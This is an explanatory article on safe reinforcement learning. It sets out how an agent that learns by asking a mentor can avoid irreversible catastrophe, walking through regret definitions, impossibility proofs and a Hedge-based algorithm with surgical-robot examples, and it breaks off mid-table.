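# When an AI agent should ask a mentor for help to avoid catastrophe while it learns

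## The decision problem: an agent, a mentor and mistakes that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Most methods have the agent try many kinds of behaviour and keep what works. This is harmless in a board game, but in an operating theatre or on a motorway some errors are permanent, and an agent that tries everything will sooner or later make one. An alternative is to let the agent ask a trusted mentor, usually a person, what to do when it meets something unfamiliar. The agent then has to decide when a question is worth asking, because if it asked about everything, the mentor might as well do the job alone.

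*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) includes a surgical robot with a human surgeon on call among its motivating examples. At each time step, the robot observes the situation (the camera image, the patient's blood pressure, the position of the instruments) and takes an action, such as cutting, clamping or holding still. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. The surgeon has a policy too, though nobody has written it down. The robot can make a query to the surgeon, who is its mentor and either shows the action they would take in that situation or takes it themselves. The time horizon, written T, is the number of time steps over which we judge the robot. T can be large. At one decision per second and six hours of surgery a day, the robot makes 21,600 decisions daily and passes a million in under seven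 weeks.

Some of those decisions can end in catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use that word for any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle to an attack on critical infrastructure.

Trial and error handles such harm badly. Many learning algorithms treat an untried action as promising until the evidence counts against it, a principle called optimism under uncertainty. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that this makes sense only if later gains can offset early mistakes. Standard algorithms for choosing among several options begin by trying every option at least once, so a robot that used one to learn which vessels to cut would also cut those it must not.

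### The Heaven or Hell problem

Reward is a number that scores each time step, and regret is how much less total reward the agent collects than a reference policy would have. Plaut and colleagues use their "Heaven or Hell" example to show why no agent can guarantee low regret without a further assumption or help. The agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't observe anything beforehand that would tell it which is which.

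*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives nearly the same example with numbers. The agent starts in a state where action *a* earns a reward of 1 and keeps it there, so it can earn 1 on every time step. Action *b* moves it to another state, where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. That state is a trap because the agent can never regain the long-term reward it loses there. A second environment could be identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped.

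Any algorithm has some probability *p* of choosing *a* on its first time step. It then falls into the trap on that step with probability 1 − *p* in the original environment and with probability *p* in the mirror image. In either case it loses the reward of the remaining T − 1 steps. The two expected regrets therefore add up to at least T − 1, so one of them is at least half of that. In one of the two environments, the algorithm's expected regret is at least 499.5 points over 1,000 steps and about half a million over a million steps. Choosing by a coin flip makes the expected loss from the first step equal in both environments, and any other probability reduces it in one by increasing it in the other.

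More data would not help, because the agent has to act before it has any. A cleverer algorithm would not help either, because the agent cannot get the information it needs on its own. A third option of doing nothing would help only if the agent already knew that doing nothing was safe, which some models without a mentor assume. If a mentor knows which environment is the real one, the agent needs to ask only once. But a robot in real use faces the same problem again and again, in situations that never repeat exactly.

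### How standard theory makes errors recoverable

Most published guarantees avoid the Heaven or Hell problem by assuming, in some form, that the agent can make up for any error.

A common form is the reset, which divides the timeline into episodes and returns the agent to its starting point after each, so that a trap affects at most the rest of one episode. Video games and simulators work like this, but a hospital robot that harms one patient can't undo the harm by starting afresh with the next. Kosoy describes a variant with no physical reset. It compares the agent in each episode with the best policy from wherever the agent already is, so traps entered in earlier episodes don't count against it. Algorithms that score well by this measure across a sufficiently general class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because at some stage they explore at random.

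Letting the robot make its fatal mistakes in a simulator before it arrives at the hospital can make unfamiliar situations rarer, but it doesn't determine what the robot should do when it meets one. Kosoy argues that a simulation may not reflect all the intricacies of the physical world. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once it is in use, and that learned models often behave unpredictably in them.

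Theorists studying agents that run without resets often assume a communicating environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time if it follows the right policy. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, calls the assumption "fairly standard" and expresses it through the environment's diameter, which is the expected travel time, under the fastest policy, between the two states that are hardest to connect. A finite diameter limits the harm from a wrong turn, because the agent can always travel back. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, write that in such an environment "there is no such thing as real danger". They call the assumption ergodicity, a word Boone keeps for a stronger condition. For communicating environments, Boone constructs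 an algorithm whose regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, T, so going from a thousand steps to a million doubles its leading term. In Heaven or Hell, no path leads out of the trap, so the diameter is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies, as is also true for a robot whose patient has died.

In bandit problems, the simplest setting, an action brings an immediate reward and does not affect later situations. Mistakes there are recoverable if losses are bounded. If no action can lose more than one point, a hundred mistakes lose at most a hundred points, and a long run of good decisions can outweigh them. But the bound treats a death as a loss of one point, or of some other fixed amount that later successes can make up for. Liaw and Plaut remove the bound and prove that an algorithm that always takes the risky action on its first step, however unfamiliar the situation,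 can have infinite expected regret.

The assumption is hardest to spot when it is part of the scoring rule. Some definitions of regret compare the agent with the reference policy on the agent's own sequence of states, and ignore whether the reference policy would have reached better ones. An agent in Hell then incurs no further regret, because all actions there are equally bad. A related standard, asymptotic optimality, requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best that anyone could achieve from its current position. Cohen and colleagues note that, by this standard, an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally".

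They also prove that meeting that standard in every computable environment is dangerous. An agent that is certain to become asymptotically optimal in all of them has to keep trying everything, because any neglected course of action might lead to something better. If the real environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself. The theorem concerns agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. An agent with narrower assumptions may avoid this result, but it needs a source for those assumptions, and they need to be true.

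### Getting knowledge from a mentor

Designers can give the agent the knowledge it needs to avoid catastrophe before learning starts. Some methods supply an exact account of which actions are forbidden, and others supply a complete policy that is safe with a margin. For a surgical robot, an account of forbidden actions would have to cover every anatomy and complication, and Kosoy observes that human knowledge is often complex, difficult to formalise and partly intuitive. García and Fernández add in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that the agent keeps exploring and can reach states its initial knowledge does not cover. A mentor on call can supply the missing knowledge when that happens, and only has to know what to do in the current situation.

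The "ask for help" setting comes from Clouse's 1996 thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, which later papers usually date to 1997. Clouse's agent either spread its requests evenly over training or asked whenever its estimates of the value of the available actions were close together. According to García and Fernández, the second rule works poorly in mazes, where the true values are close together almost everywhere. They trace the broader idea of a program that learns from advice to a 1959 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy.

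Clouse's rules came without a bound on the harm an agent might do while it learned. Proving such a bound requires a measure of success that penalizes an agent for entering a trap.

### Regret, and the chance of getting through safely

Regret usually compares the agent with the best possible policy. Work on mentors more often compares the agent with the mentor, who may be imperfect. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's, where both start in the same situation and each then faces the consequences of its own actions. This definition penalizes the agent for actions that lead it into a worse situation, which the forgiving definitions do not. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, nearly the largest possible.

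A guarantee about regret describes how it grows with T. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average per time step goes to zero. For example, if regret equals the square root of T, it is 100 after 10,000 steps, an average of 0.01 per step, and 1,000 after a million steps, an average of 0.001 per step. That is a good result for ordinary losses of reward, but if each unit of regret stood for a patient's death, the number of deaths would rise from 100 to 1,000 even as the average per step fell.

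When we count catastrophe itself, the goal is therefore subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as T grows. The definition compares separate runs with different horizons, so it does not require an agent that has already done worse than its mentor to undo the loss by running for longer. An agent that knows it will face a million decisions can set a stricter threshold for asking than one that will face a thousand, and can end up with a smaller total risk over its whole run.

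Plaut and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, build the requirement into the payoffs. The payoff on each time step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened before. Write these probabilities as μ₁, μ₂ and so on up to μ_T. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting through the whole run safely is their product,

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The steps need not be independent of one another for this to hold, because each factor is already conditional on survival so far.

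If every step is 99.9% safe, the average payoff is a high 0.999, but the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a catastrophe is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The surgical robot, which makes 21,600 decisions a day, would have less than one chance in a billion of finishing its first day. To have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps, the agent must keep the risk per step near one in 100,000. Over 100,000 steps, that same risk again leaves only a 37% chance. Any fixed risk per step, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough run, so the average risk per step has to shrink faster than 1/T as the number of steps, T, grows.

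Regret in this model is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04. Low regret shows that the agent is safe only if the mentor is safe. If the mentor is almost sure to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even an agent with no skill can have low regret. Plaut and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that it may be better to forgo an application if no reliably safe mentor exists for it. They also assume that the agent never observes its payoffs. In practice, one can see whether a catastrophe happened, and perhaps whether there was a close call, but not the probability of catastrophe. The agent learns about safety only from the mentor's answers.

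When the aim is high reward as well as safety, sublinear regret is again the right target, provided that the mentor and the agent each face the consequences of their own actions. Falling into a trap early in the run adds regret proportional to T. If the agent's chance of falling into one stayed fixed as T grew, even at 1%, its regret would also grow in proportion to T and so would not be sublinear.

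In both papers, Plaut and colleagues require a good agent to have low regret and a query rate that goes to zero as T grows. The query rate is the share of time steps on which the agent queries the mentor. Either requirement is trivial to meet without the other. A robot that consults the surgeon before every movement has no regret but saves the surgeon no work, while a robot that never asks has a query rate of zero but is back in Heaven or Hell. The second requirement still allows the number of queries to grow without limit. For example, an agent that made 100 queries in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in the first million would meet it if that pattern continued. Plaut and colleagues treat regret and query rate separately because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other.

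### How hard the mentor's policy is to learn

An agent that seldom asks for help must predict what the mentor would do in situations where it did not ask. Whether it can do so depends on the policy class, the set of policies assumed to include the mentor's. The agent knows the class but must learn which policy in it the mentor follows. If the class contained every possible policy, the agent could not use the mentor's answers in some situations to predict the answers in others. Learning theory has two standard measures of how far a class is from that extreme, and both are simplest when there are only two actions to choose from.

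VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. Suppose the surgeon pauses the operation whenever a bleeding monitor, scaled from 0 to 1, reads above some threshold, and the robot knows this rule but not the threshold. For a single reading of 0.4, some thresholds lead to a pause and others do not, so both actions are possible. But for any two different readings, such as 0.4 and 0.7, no threshold makes the surgeon pause at the lower one and carry on at the higher one. The class therefore has a VC dimension of 1, which makes it one of the easiest to learn.

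The Littlestone dimension, named after Nick Littlestone, is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the learner by choosing each new situation based on everything that has happened so far. The adversary represents the worst case. It must stay consistent with some policy in the class but need not choose that policy in advance. With the bleeding monitor, it can start at 0.5 and declare the robot's predicted action wrong, whatever that action is. Half the range of thresholds is then still possible, and the adversary can repeat the move at the middle of that half. The robot makes a mistake every round, and because an interval can be halved forever, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, even though the VC dimension is 1. If the monitor had only 1,024 possible threshold settings, the adversary could force only ten mistakes this way, and the dimension would be 10. Plaut and colleagues'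 proof uses a classical result of Littlestone's, which provides an algorithm that never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension, as long as it sees the right action after every step.

Smoothed inputs rule out unrealistic sequences of readings, such as those that home in on a surgeon's exact threshold to twenty binary places, without assuming that situations arrive purely at random. The adversary may choose only the probability distribution from which the next situation comes, and a parameter σ, between 0 and 1, limits how concentrated that distribution can be. No set of situations may have more than 1/σ times the probability that an even spread would give it. If σ is 0.1, then after twenty halvings the range of thresholds still in doubt is about a millionth of the scale, so the next reading falls inside it with a probability of at most about one in 100,000, and the adversary's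 strategy fails. Plaut and colleagues cite a proof by Haghtalab and colleagues that under smoothed inputs a finite VC dimension is enough for sublinear regret. The surgeon's threshold rule is therefore learnable under smoothed inputs, though not in the worst case.

These results limit how many mistakes a learner makes, but not how much harm each mistake does. Ten errors in a million steps is excellent by the usual measure, even though each error could kill a patient. The results also assume that the learner sees the right answer after every step, whereas an agent with a mentor sees it only when it asks. To limit the harm from the remaining errors, Plaut and colleagues also assume that an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as good in a similar one, which they call local generalization.

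## Impossibility proofs: when rare questions make catastrophe nearly certain

One answer from a mentor solves the Heaven or Hell problem, but that answer covers only the situation the agent asked about. Plaut and colleagues prove in the final, 2025 version of their paper on avoiding catastrophe that some mentors are too complicated for an agent to follow safely if it seldom asks for help.

The theorem covers every algorithm whose number of queries is sublinear in T. In the worst case, such an agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run goes to zero as T grows, even if the mentor's chance is 100%. Regret, defined as the mentor's chance minus the agent's, then goes to 1, its maximum.

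The 2025 version states the theorem with a stricter measure, the difference between the logarithms of the two chances. Suppose the mentor has a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 0.01% chance. The plain difference is less than 0.01, which looks harmless, while the difference in logarithms is about 4.6 because the agent is a hundred times less likely to survive. This measure has no upper limit, and in the worst case it grows at least in proportion to

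L × √(T / (Q + 1)).

Here Q is the expected number of queries in the case where the agent asks most, and L limits how much the risk of an action can differ between similar situations. The added 1 keeps the formula defined when the agent never asks. If Q grows more slowly than T, T/Q grows without limit, and so does the regret. If the agent queries on a fixed 10% of time steps, T/Q stays at ten no matter how long the run lasts, and the theorem no longer implies that catastrophe becomes certain.

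The proof gives the agent favourable conditions in most other respects. Each situation is a single number between 0 and 1, drawn at random with all values equally likely. The agent has two actions, their risks never change, and the mentor never makes a mistake. The agent's only difficulty is not knowing the mentor's policy.

### A mentor built from coin flips

We use the reading on the previous section's bleeding monitor, scaled from 0 to 1, as the situation. We divide the scale into f(T) sections of equal width, where f(T) may depend on the time horizon T. For each section, an independent coin flip decides whether the safe action is to pause the operation or to carry on. The surgeon knows every result and always takes the safe action. The robot therefore learns from each answer what is safe throughout one section, but nothing about any other.

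Local generalization limits how dangerous the wrong action can be. It assumes that if the agent uses the mentor's action from one situation in another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Two readings on either side of a section boundary can be almost identical and yet have different safe actions, so a wrong action there must add almost no risk of catastrophe. That added risk can grow by at most L per unit of distance from the boundary. The middle of a section is 1/(2f(T)) from the nearest boundary, so the added risk reaches at most L/(2f(T)) there, and it averages half of that, L/(4f(T)), over the section.

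Plaut and colleagues set the risk of catastrophe from a wrong action to this maximum everywhere. With L = 1 and 100 sections, the risk is 0.5% in the middle of a section and zero at its edges. Because the risk is zero at the edges, they can choose the safe action in each section without regard to its neighbours.

The robot never observes these risks, so it cannot learn which action is safe in a section by acting there. If it makes Q queries, it must guess in at least f(T) − Q sections. On average, half of those guesses will be wrong, whatever method it uses.

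### Choosing the number of sections

Suppose T is 10,000, L is 1 and the robot makes ten queries. Suppose also, in the robot's favor, that the queries fall in ten different sections and that it has the answers from the start. In all other sections, it flips its own coin at every step.

With 100 sections, about 9,000 of the 10,000 readings fall where the robot has no answer, and it takes the wrong action on about 4,500 of them. No single decision carries more than a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, but the wrong actions carry an average risk of 0.0025 each, which adds up to 11.25. The chance of surviving many small risks is roughly *e* to the power of minus their sum, which here is about 0.000013, or 1 in 77,000.

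The same calculation with other numbers of sections gives very different results:

| Sections | Share without an answer | Average cost of a wrong action | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.025 | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 0.0125 | less than 1 in 10 trillion |
| 100 | 90% | 0.0025 | about 1 in 77,000 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.00025 | about 29% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.000025 | about 88% |

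With ten sections, the robot can learn the whole policy from ten queries. With 10,000 sections, it guesses in almost all of them, but they are so narrow that its errors do very little harm.

The proof does not work with f(T) = T, which gives as many sections as time steps, because the total risk then stays constant as T grows. The robot makes about T/2 wrong guesses, each with an average catastrophe risk of L/(4T), so the risks add up to L/8 for any T. With L = 1, the chance of survival stays near 88% whether the run lasts ten thousand steps or ten billion.

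For the chance to go to zero, f(T) must grow faster than the number of queries, Q, so that most sections remain without an answer, but more slowly than T, so that the total loss keeps rising. Plaut and colleagues set f(T) to the square root of Q × T, which is larger than Q by the same factor as T is larger than f(T). This choice meets both conditions whenever Q is sublinear in T.

A robot that makes √T queries over T steps asks more questions as T grows, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe still falls. Over 10,000 steps it makes 100 queries, the formula gives 1,000 sections, and the robot has about a 32% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Over a million steps it makes 1,000 queries and has a 2% chance. Over 100 million steps it makes 10,000 queries and has a chance of about 1 in 240,000.

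### From an estimate to a proof

These figures are for a robot that guesses at random on each step. In the 100-section example, a robot that makes one guess per section and sticks to it does slightly better on average, at about 1 in 38,000, because some sequences of coin flips suit its guesses. The proof has to cover every algorithm, including ones that choose their queries cleverly.

Plaut and colleagues therefore count only part of the damage. They look at readings in the middle half of each section, where a wrong action costs at least L/(4f(T)). In any section where the agent never asked, it must take one of the two actions at least half the time, and there is a 50% chance that the coin made that action the wrong one. Standard bounds on sums of random events then show that, with high probability, enough sections go wrong and enough readings fall in them for the total cost to be at least

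L × T × (f(T) − Q) / (128 × f(T)²).

In the example with 100 sections and ten queries, this minimum is about 0.7, far below the estimate of 11.25. With probability above 99% over the coin flips and the readings, it shows only that the robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 50%. The theorem still holds, because the minimum also grows without limit when f(T) is chosen as above.

The last step turns an average into a worst case. If an algorithm does this badly on average over all possible sequences of coin flips, there must be at least one sequence on which it does at least as badly. The mentor in the theorem is a surgeon who follows that sequence. This surgeon may be different for each algorithm and time horizon.

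### Which mentors the theorem covers

The robot could eventually learn a surgeon's policy that had only 100 fixed sections. If it knew where the boundaries were, it could ask once in each section and then work without error for any number of steps. The proof therefore requires possible surgeons whose policies become more complex as T grows, and an agent that cannot rule any of them out.

VC dimension makes this precise. If we take one reading from each of the 100 sections, the coins can produce every possible combination of actions for those readings, so the class of policies has a VC dimension of 100. In general the dimension is f(T), which grows without limit, so the construction needs a class of infinite VC dimension. The surgeon's policy of pausing above a single threshold belongs to a class of dimension 1, and the theorem implies nothing about that class. Plaut and colleagues give an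 algorithm that avoids the impossibility result when the dimension is finite and the inputs are smoothed.

Plaut and colleagues write in their abstract that an agent that asks too rarely is "nearly guaranteed to cause catastrophe". This is true for the worst mentor in an unlimited class, but it doesn't predict what will happen with any particular robot and surgeon. Few surgeons can have a policy that resembles thousands of independent coin flips. To rely on that, however, a designer has to specify a class of simpler policies that contains the surgeon's, and the algorithm that avoids the impossibility result takes this class as an input.

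The theorem also allows for an agent that adjusts how often it asks to suit the mentor. Q is the number of queries in the worst case over all mentors, so an agent that asked a simple mentor rarely and a very complicated one almost constantly would not count as sublinear. It could be safe with both, but its designer could not promise in advance that it would ever need the mentor only rarely.

### When a single mistake is fatal

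The coin-flip mentor's policy is hard to follow, even though local generalization limits the harm from each error. In an appendix, Plaut and colleagues drop the local generalization assumption and prove a second impossibility result, this time for mentors with a very simple policy.

Suppose the surgeon pauses only when the monitor's reading falls within one particular band. Policies of this form have a VC dimension of 2, because a band can be chosen to produce any combination of actions at two readings, but no band makes the surgeon pause at the outer two of three readings and carry on at the middle one. These policies are therefore learnable under random inputs by the usual standard, an error rate that goes to zero.

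Without local generalization, though, an action that differs from the surgeon's may be certain to cause a catastrophe, in which case the robot survives only if it makes no mistakes.

The proof again divides the scale into equal sections and chooses one at random as the band. If there are 100 sections and the robot asks in ten of them, there is a 90% chance that it never asks in the band. Over 10,000 steps, some readings are practically certain to fall there. If the robot carries on in every section where it has not asked, it makes a fatal error in the band. If it pauses in one of those sections, it has at best a 1 in 90 chance of having picked the band. Its chance of catastrophe is therefore at least about 89%. With a million steps, 100 queries and 10,000 sections, it is about 99%. As the number of steps T grows, the probability of catastrophe goes to 1 for any algorithm whose number of queries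 grows sublinearly in T.

Under local generalization with L = 1, the robot would lose at most 0.005 per step by carrying on within a band one hundredth of the scale wide. It could survive a few such errors, and would have time to come across the band and ask about it.

Some policy classes are safe to learn even when every mistake is fatal. If the surgeon pauses above a single threshold and readings are random, the robot can avoid every mistake by asking whenever a reading falls between the highest at which the surgeon carried on and the lowest at which they paused. This gap shrinks quickly, so the robot needs on average fewer than 20 queries in 10,000 steps and fewer than 30 in a million. The band is harder to learn because answers outside it reveal very little about where it is. Plaut and colleagues conclude that some assumption about how knowledge carries over between situations is necessary,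 though it need not be local generalization. They mention Bayesian inference, in which the agent updates the probabilities of a set of hypotheses, as a possible alternative.

### The unsettled case

Both impossibility proofs use random inputs. Plaut and colleagues also consider an adversary who chooses every situation exactly, while local generalization still holds. They have an algorithm for this setting if the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension. If the Littlestone dimension is infinite but the VC dimension is finite, they have neither a general algorithm nor a proof that none exists.

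In standard online learning, the answer is known to be no, because sublinear regret against an adversary is possible only if the Littlestone dimension is finite. An adversary can force errors by homing in on the surgeon's threshold, but these errors matter less when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. Under local generalization, a wrong action close to the threshold does almost no harm, so the adversary can force many errors only by making them nearly harmless.

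Plaut and colleagues use this to show that an agent can follow a threshold rule safely even against an adversary, with total regret and query rate both going to zero. Their proof applies when a single number describes the situation and the mentor's action changes at most a fixed number of times as that number increases. The proof relies on counting the points where the action changes. With two or more numbers, the action changes along curves or surfaces instead, and the same counting argument does not apply.

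## Safety proofs that rest on similarity between situations

Plaut and colleagues designed their main algorithm for situations described by any number of measurements. It predicts the mentor's action, follows that prediction in familiar situations, and asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. Its regret and query rate both go to zero as T grows if either the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are smoothed, or the Littlestone dimension is finite. The proof also relies on local generalization, which determines what must count as familiar.

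### What local generalization requires

For any two situations x and x′ and any time step t, the assumption is that

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μₜ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on step t if the agent takes action a in x. The left side is the difference in that chance between taking the mentor's action for x and borrowing the mentor's action from x′, when the agent is in x. Each situation is written as a list of n numbers, and ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two. L limits how much the chance can change per unit of distance. If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, borrowing the action changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01.

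Both terms on the left concern the same situation, so the formula doesn't compare how dangerous x and x′ are. If the mentor takes the same action in both, the left side is zero and the condition holds, even if one is much more dangerous than the other.

Lipschitz continuity, a more familiar assumption in learning theory, means that each action's payoff differs between two situations by at most a constant L times the distance between them. If the mentor always takes the best action, this implies local generalization with constant 2L. Suppose the agent is in x and copies the action the mentor would take in x′. The copied action's payoff in x is at most L times the distance below its payoff in x′. In x′ it is the best action, so it does at least as well there as the action the mentor would take in x. That second action's payoff in x′ is at most L times the distance below its payoff in x. In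 x, the copied action's payoff is therefore at most 2L times the distance below that of the mentor's action.

### A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. If it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. Suppose a radiologist ignores spots up to 3 mm and orders a biopsy for anything larger. If size in millimetres is the only number used to describe a spot, local generalization requires that ignoring the 3.1 mm spot is at most 0.1 × L riskier than ordering the biopsy.

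One objection is that risk can jump. Suppose that ignoring any spot over 3 mm adds a 5% risk of a fatal missed cancer. The 3.1 mm spot then requires L to be at least 0.5, a spot of 3.001 mm requires at least 50, and because spots can be arbitrarily close to the cutoff, no value of L is large enough. The jump causes this problem only if the radiologist's action also changes at 3 mm, which it wouldn't if they ordered a biopsy for everything over 2 mm. But a good radiologist changes their action where the risk jumps, so the objection applies in the cases that matter most.

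Plaut and colleagues reply that the problem comes from describing the spot by its size alone, and that a better encoding would treat the two spots as dissimilar. For example, we could add 1 to the value for every spot over 3 mm, so that 3.1 becomes 4.1. Any two spots on opposite sides of the cutoff are then more than one unit apart, and L = 0.05 is enough. The agent only needs to find out how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one in its records. It doesn't need to know the encoding or L.

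This reply saves the assumption by building more knowledge into the distance measure. Whoever supplies the distances must know that something changes at 3 mm, which is part of what the agent was meant to learn from the radiologist. At the extreme, we could place situations far apart whenever the mentor treats them differently. Local generalization would then hold with a small L, but the distance measure would already contain the mentor's whole policy. Plaut and colleagues accept that detecting unfamiliar situations is "far from trivial" but argue that it is easier than constructing a full encoding.

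### The algorithm, line by line

The prediction part of the algorithm is a version of Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. Hedge keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy is wrong. It needs a finite list of candidates, but even the surgeon's simple rule, to pause above some threshold, allows infinitely many thresholds. The algorithm therefore starts by replacing the policy class with a finite list, called a cover. For smoothed inputs, every policy in the class must agree with some policy in the cover in all but a fraction ε of evenly spread situations. If the class has VC dimension d, there is a cover with at most (41/ε)^d policies.

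The designer chooses ε, which also fixes how often the agent asks at random and the distance r = ε^(1/n) beyond which a situation counts as unfamiliar. All weights start at 1, and the agent's store of answered situations starts empty. Each time step then goes as follows:

1. With probability p = 1/√(εT), the agent queries the mentor, whatever the situation. It multiplies the weight of every policy that predicted the wrong action by a number slightly below 1, and selects a policy that was right. (If every policy was wrong, the weights stay the same.)
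2. If it did not make a random query, it selects a policy by lottery, with chances proportional to the weights.
3. It looks up the action that the selected policy proposes, and finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor took that same action. If that situation is more than r away, or there is none, the agent queries the mentor, unless it has just done so, takes the mentor's action and stores the situation with the answer.
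4. If the stored situation is within r, the agent takes the proposed action.

The agent updates its weights only after random queries, and it stores only situations that fail the distance test. Plaut and colleagues explain that storing the mentor's other answers would complicate the proof without improving the bounds.

Suppose that the surgeon pauses above a bleeding reading of 0.55, and that the robot has three candidate policies, with thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Let r be 0.1, and let each wrong prediction halve a policy's weight. Six readings might go like this:

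| Reading | Random query? | Selected threshold and its action | Nearest stored reading with that action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | No | 0.50, carry on | None | Robot asks, surgeon carries on, robot stores 0.20 |
| 0.14 | No | 0.50, carry on | 0.20 (0.06 away) | Robot carries on without asking |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.50, pause | None | Surgeon pauses, weight of 0.75 halves, robot stores 0.60 |
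| 0.28 | No | 0.25, pause | 0.60 (0.32 away) | Robot asks, surgeon carries on, robot stores 0.28 |
| 0.53 | No | 0.50, pause | 0.60 (0.07 away) | Robot pauses without asking, which is a mistake |
| 0.35 | Yes | 0.50, carry on | 0.28 (0.07 away) | Surgeon carries on, weight of 0.25 halves, robot stores nothing |

At a reading of 0.28, the lottery selected a bad policy, and the robot was about to pause. The distance test caught the error because the surgeon had carried on at the nearby reading of 0.20. At 0.53, the robot paused when the surgeon would have carried on. The test missed this error because the surgeon had paused at 0.60, which is only 0.07 away. By local generalization, the wrong pause therefore adds at most 0.07 × L to the risk. After six readings, the policy with threshold 0.50 has half the total weight.

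### Few mistakes, each of them cheap

For a run of a million steps with a single reading, Plaut and colleagues' settings give ε = r = 0.0001 and p = 10%. Each recorded wrong prediction then lowers a policy's weight by only 0.7%, so the weight halves after about 98 of them.

One part of the proof limits the number of wrong proposals, using a 2024 result by Matteo Russo and colleagues about Hedge with random queries. If there are N policies on the list, the expected number of wrong proposals exceeds that of the best listed policy by at most ln(N)/p². The length of the run affects this limit only through the choice of N and p. For threshold rules, N is at most 410,000, so ln(N) is at most about 12.9 and the limit is about 1,290. The best policy on the list may differ from the surgeon's on one reading in 10,000, which adds at most 100 wrong proposals over a million steps if readings are evenly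 spread. Over those million steps, the robot should therefore make fewer than about 1,400 wrong proposals on average.

Russo and colleagues state their result for inputs that an adversary fixes in advance. A robot's actions affect what it sees next, so Plaut and colleagues extend the result to adversaries who react to earlier events. The extension works because the decision to make a random query is independent of all earlier events.

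The other part of the proof limits how much risk each mistake can add. The robot acts without asking only if the mentor took the same action in a stored situation at most r away. Local generalization then implies that the action is at most L × r riskier than the mentor's. This bound holds on every step, however bad the predictions are.

The guarantee depends on limiting both the number of mistakes and the risk each one adds. When L is 1, the 1,400 mistakes each add at most 0.0001 to the risk of catastrophe, or at most 0.14 in total. So if the surgeon never causes a catastrophe, the robot has at least an 86% chance of completing all million steps without one. Any one of those mistakes could be fatal if its risk weren't limited, and an added risk of 0.0001 on every step would sum to 100, making catastrophe practically certain.

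### Counting the questions

With p at 10%, the robot makes about 100,000 random queries in a million steps. The queries that the distance test triggers are harder to count.

The usual packing argument doesn't limit the number of queries here, because stored readings can be too close together. If they were all more than 0.0001 apart, a scale from 0 to 1 would have room for only about 10,000 of them, so the test could trigger only about 10,000 queries. But in the six-step run, the robot stored both 0.20 and 0.28, although r was 0.1. It had proposed the wrong action at 0.28, so it compared that reading only with those where the surgeon had paused. If Hedge kept proposing the wrong action, the robot could store any number of nearly identical readings.

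Plaut and colleagues solve this by counting queries that follow wrong proposals separately from those that follow right ones. There can be no more queries after wrong proposals than there are wrong proposals, which the proof has already limited to about 1,400. For right proposals, the packing argument works for each action separately. When the robot correctly proposes carrying on and the test triggers a query, the reading is stored with that action. The test will then not trigger a query if the robot correctly proposes carrying on at a reading less than r away. With a threshold rule, the readings for the two actions also lie on different parts of the scale, so there can be at most about 10,000 of these queries across both actions. With the random queries included, the total is about 111,000 queries in a million steps.

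### The bounds, and the cost of extra dimensions

In general, up to a constant factor, the expected regret is at most

(d × L) / (σ × μ₀) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

and the expected number of queries is at most

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) × log T + Dⁿ).

Here σ limits how concentrated the inputs can be (it is absent from the bounds for adversarial inputs), μ₀ is a lower limit on the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe on any step, and Dⁿ is the nth power of the distance between the two most dissimilar situations in a run, averaged over runs. These formulas are for two actions. With more than two, the agent runs a copy of the algorithm for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it, and both bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions.

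For a million steps, the powers of T alone give these values:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Distance threshold r | Queries | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
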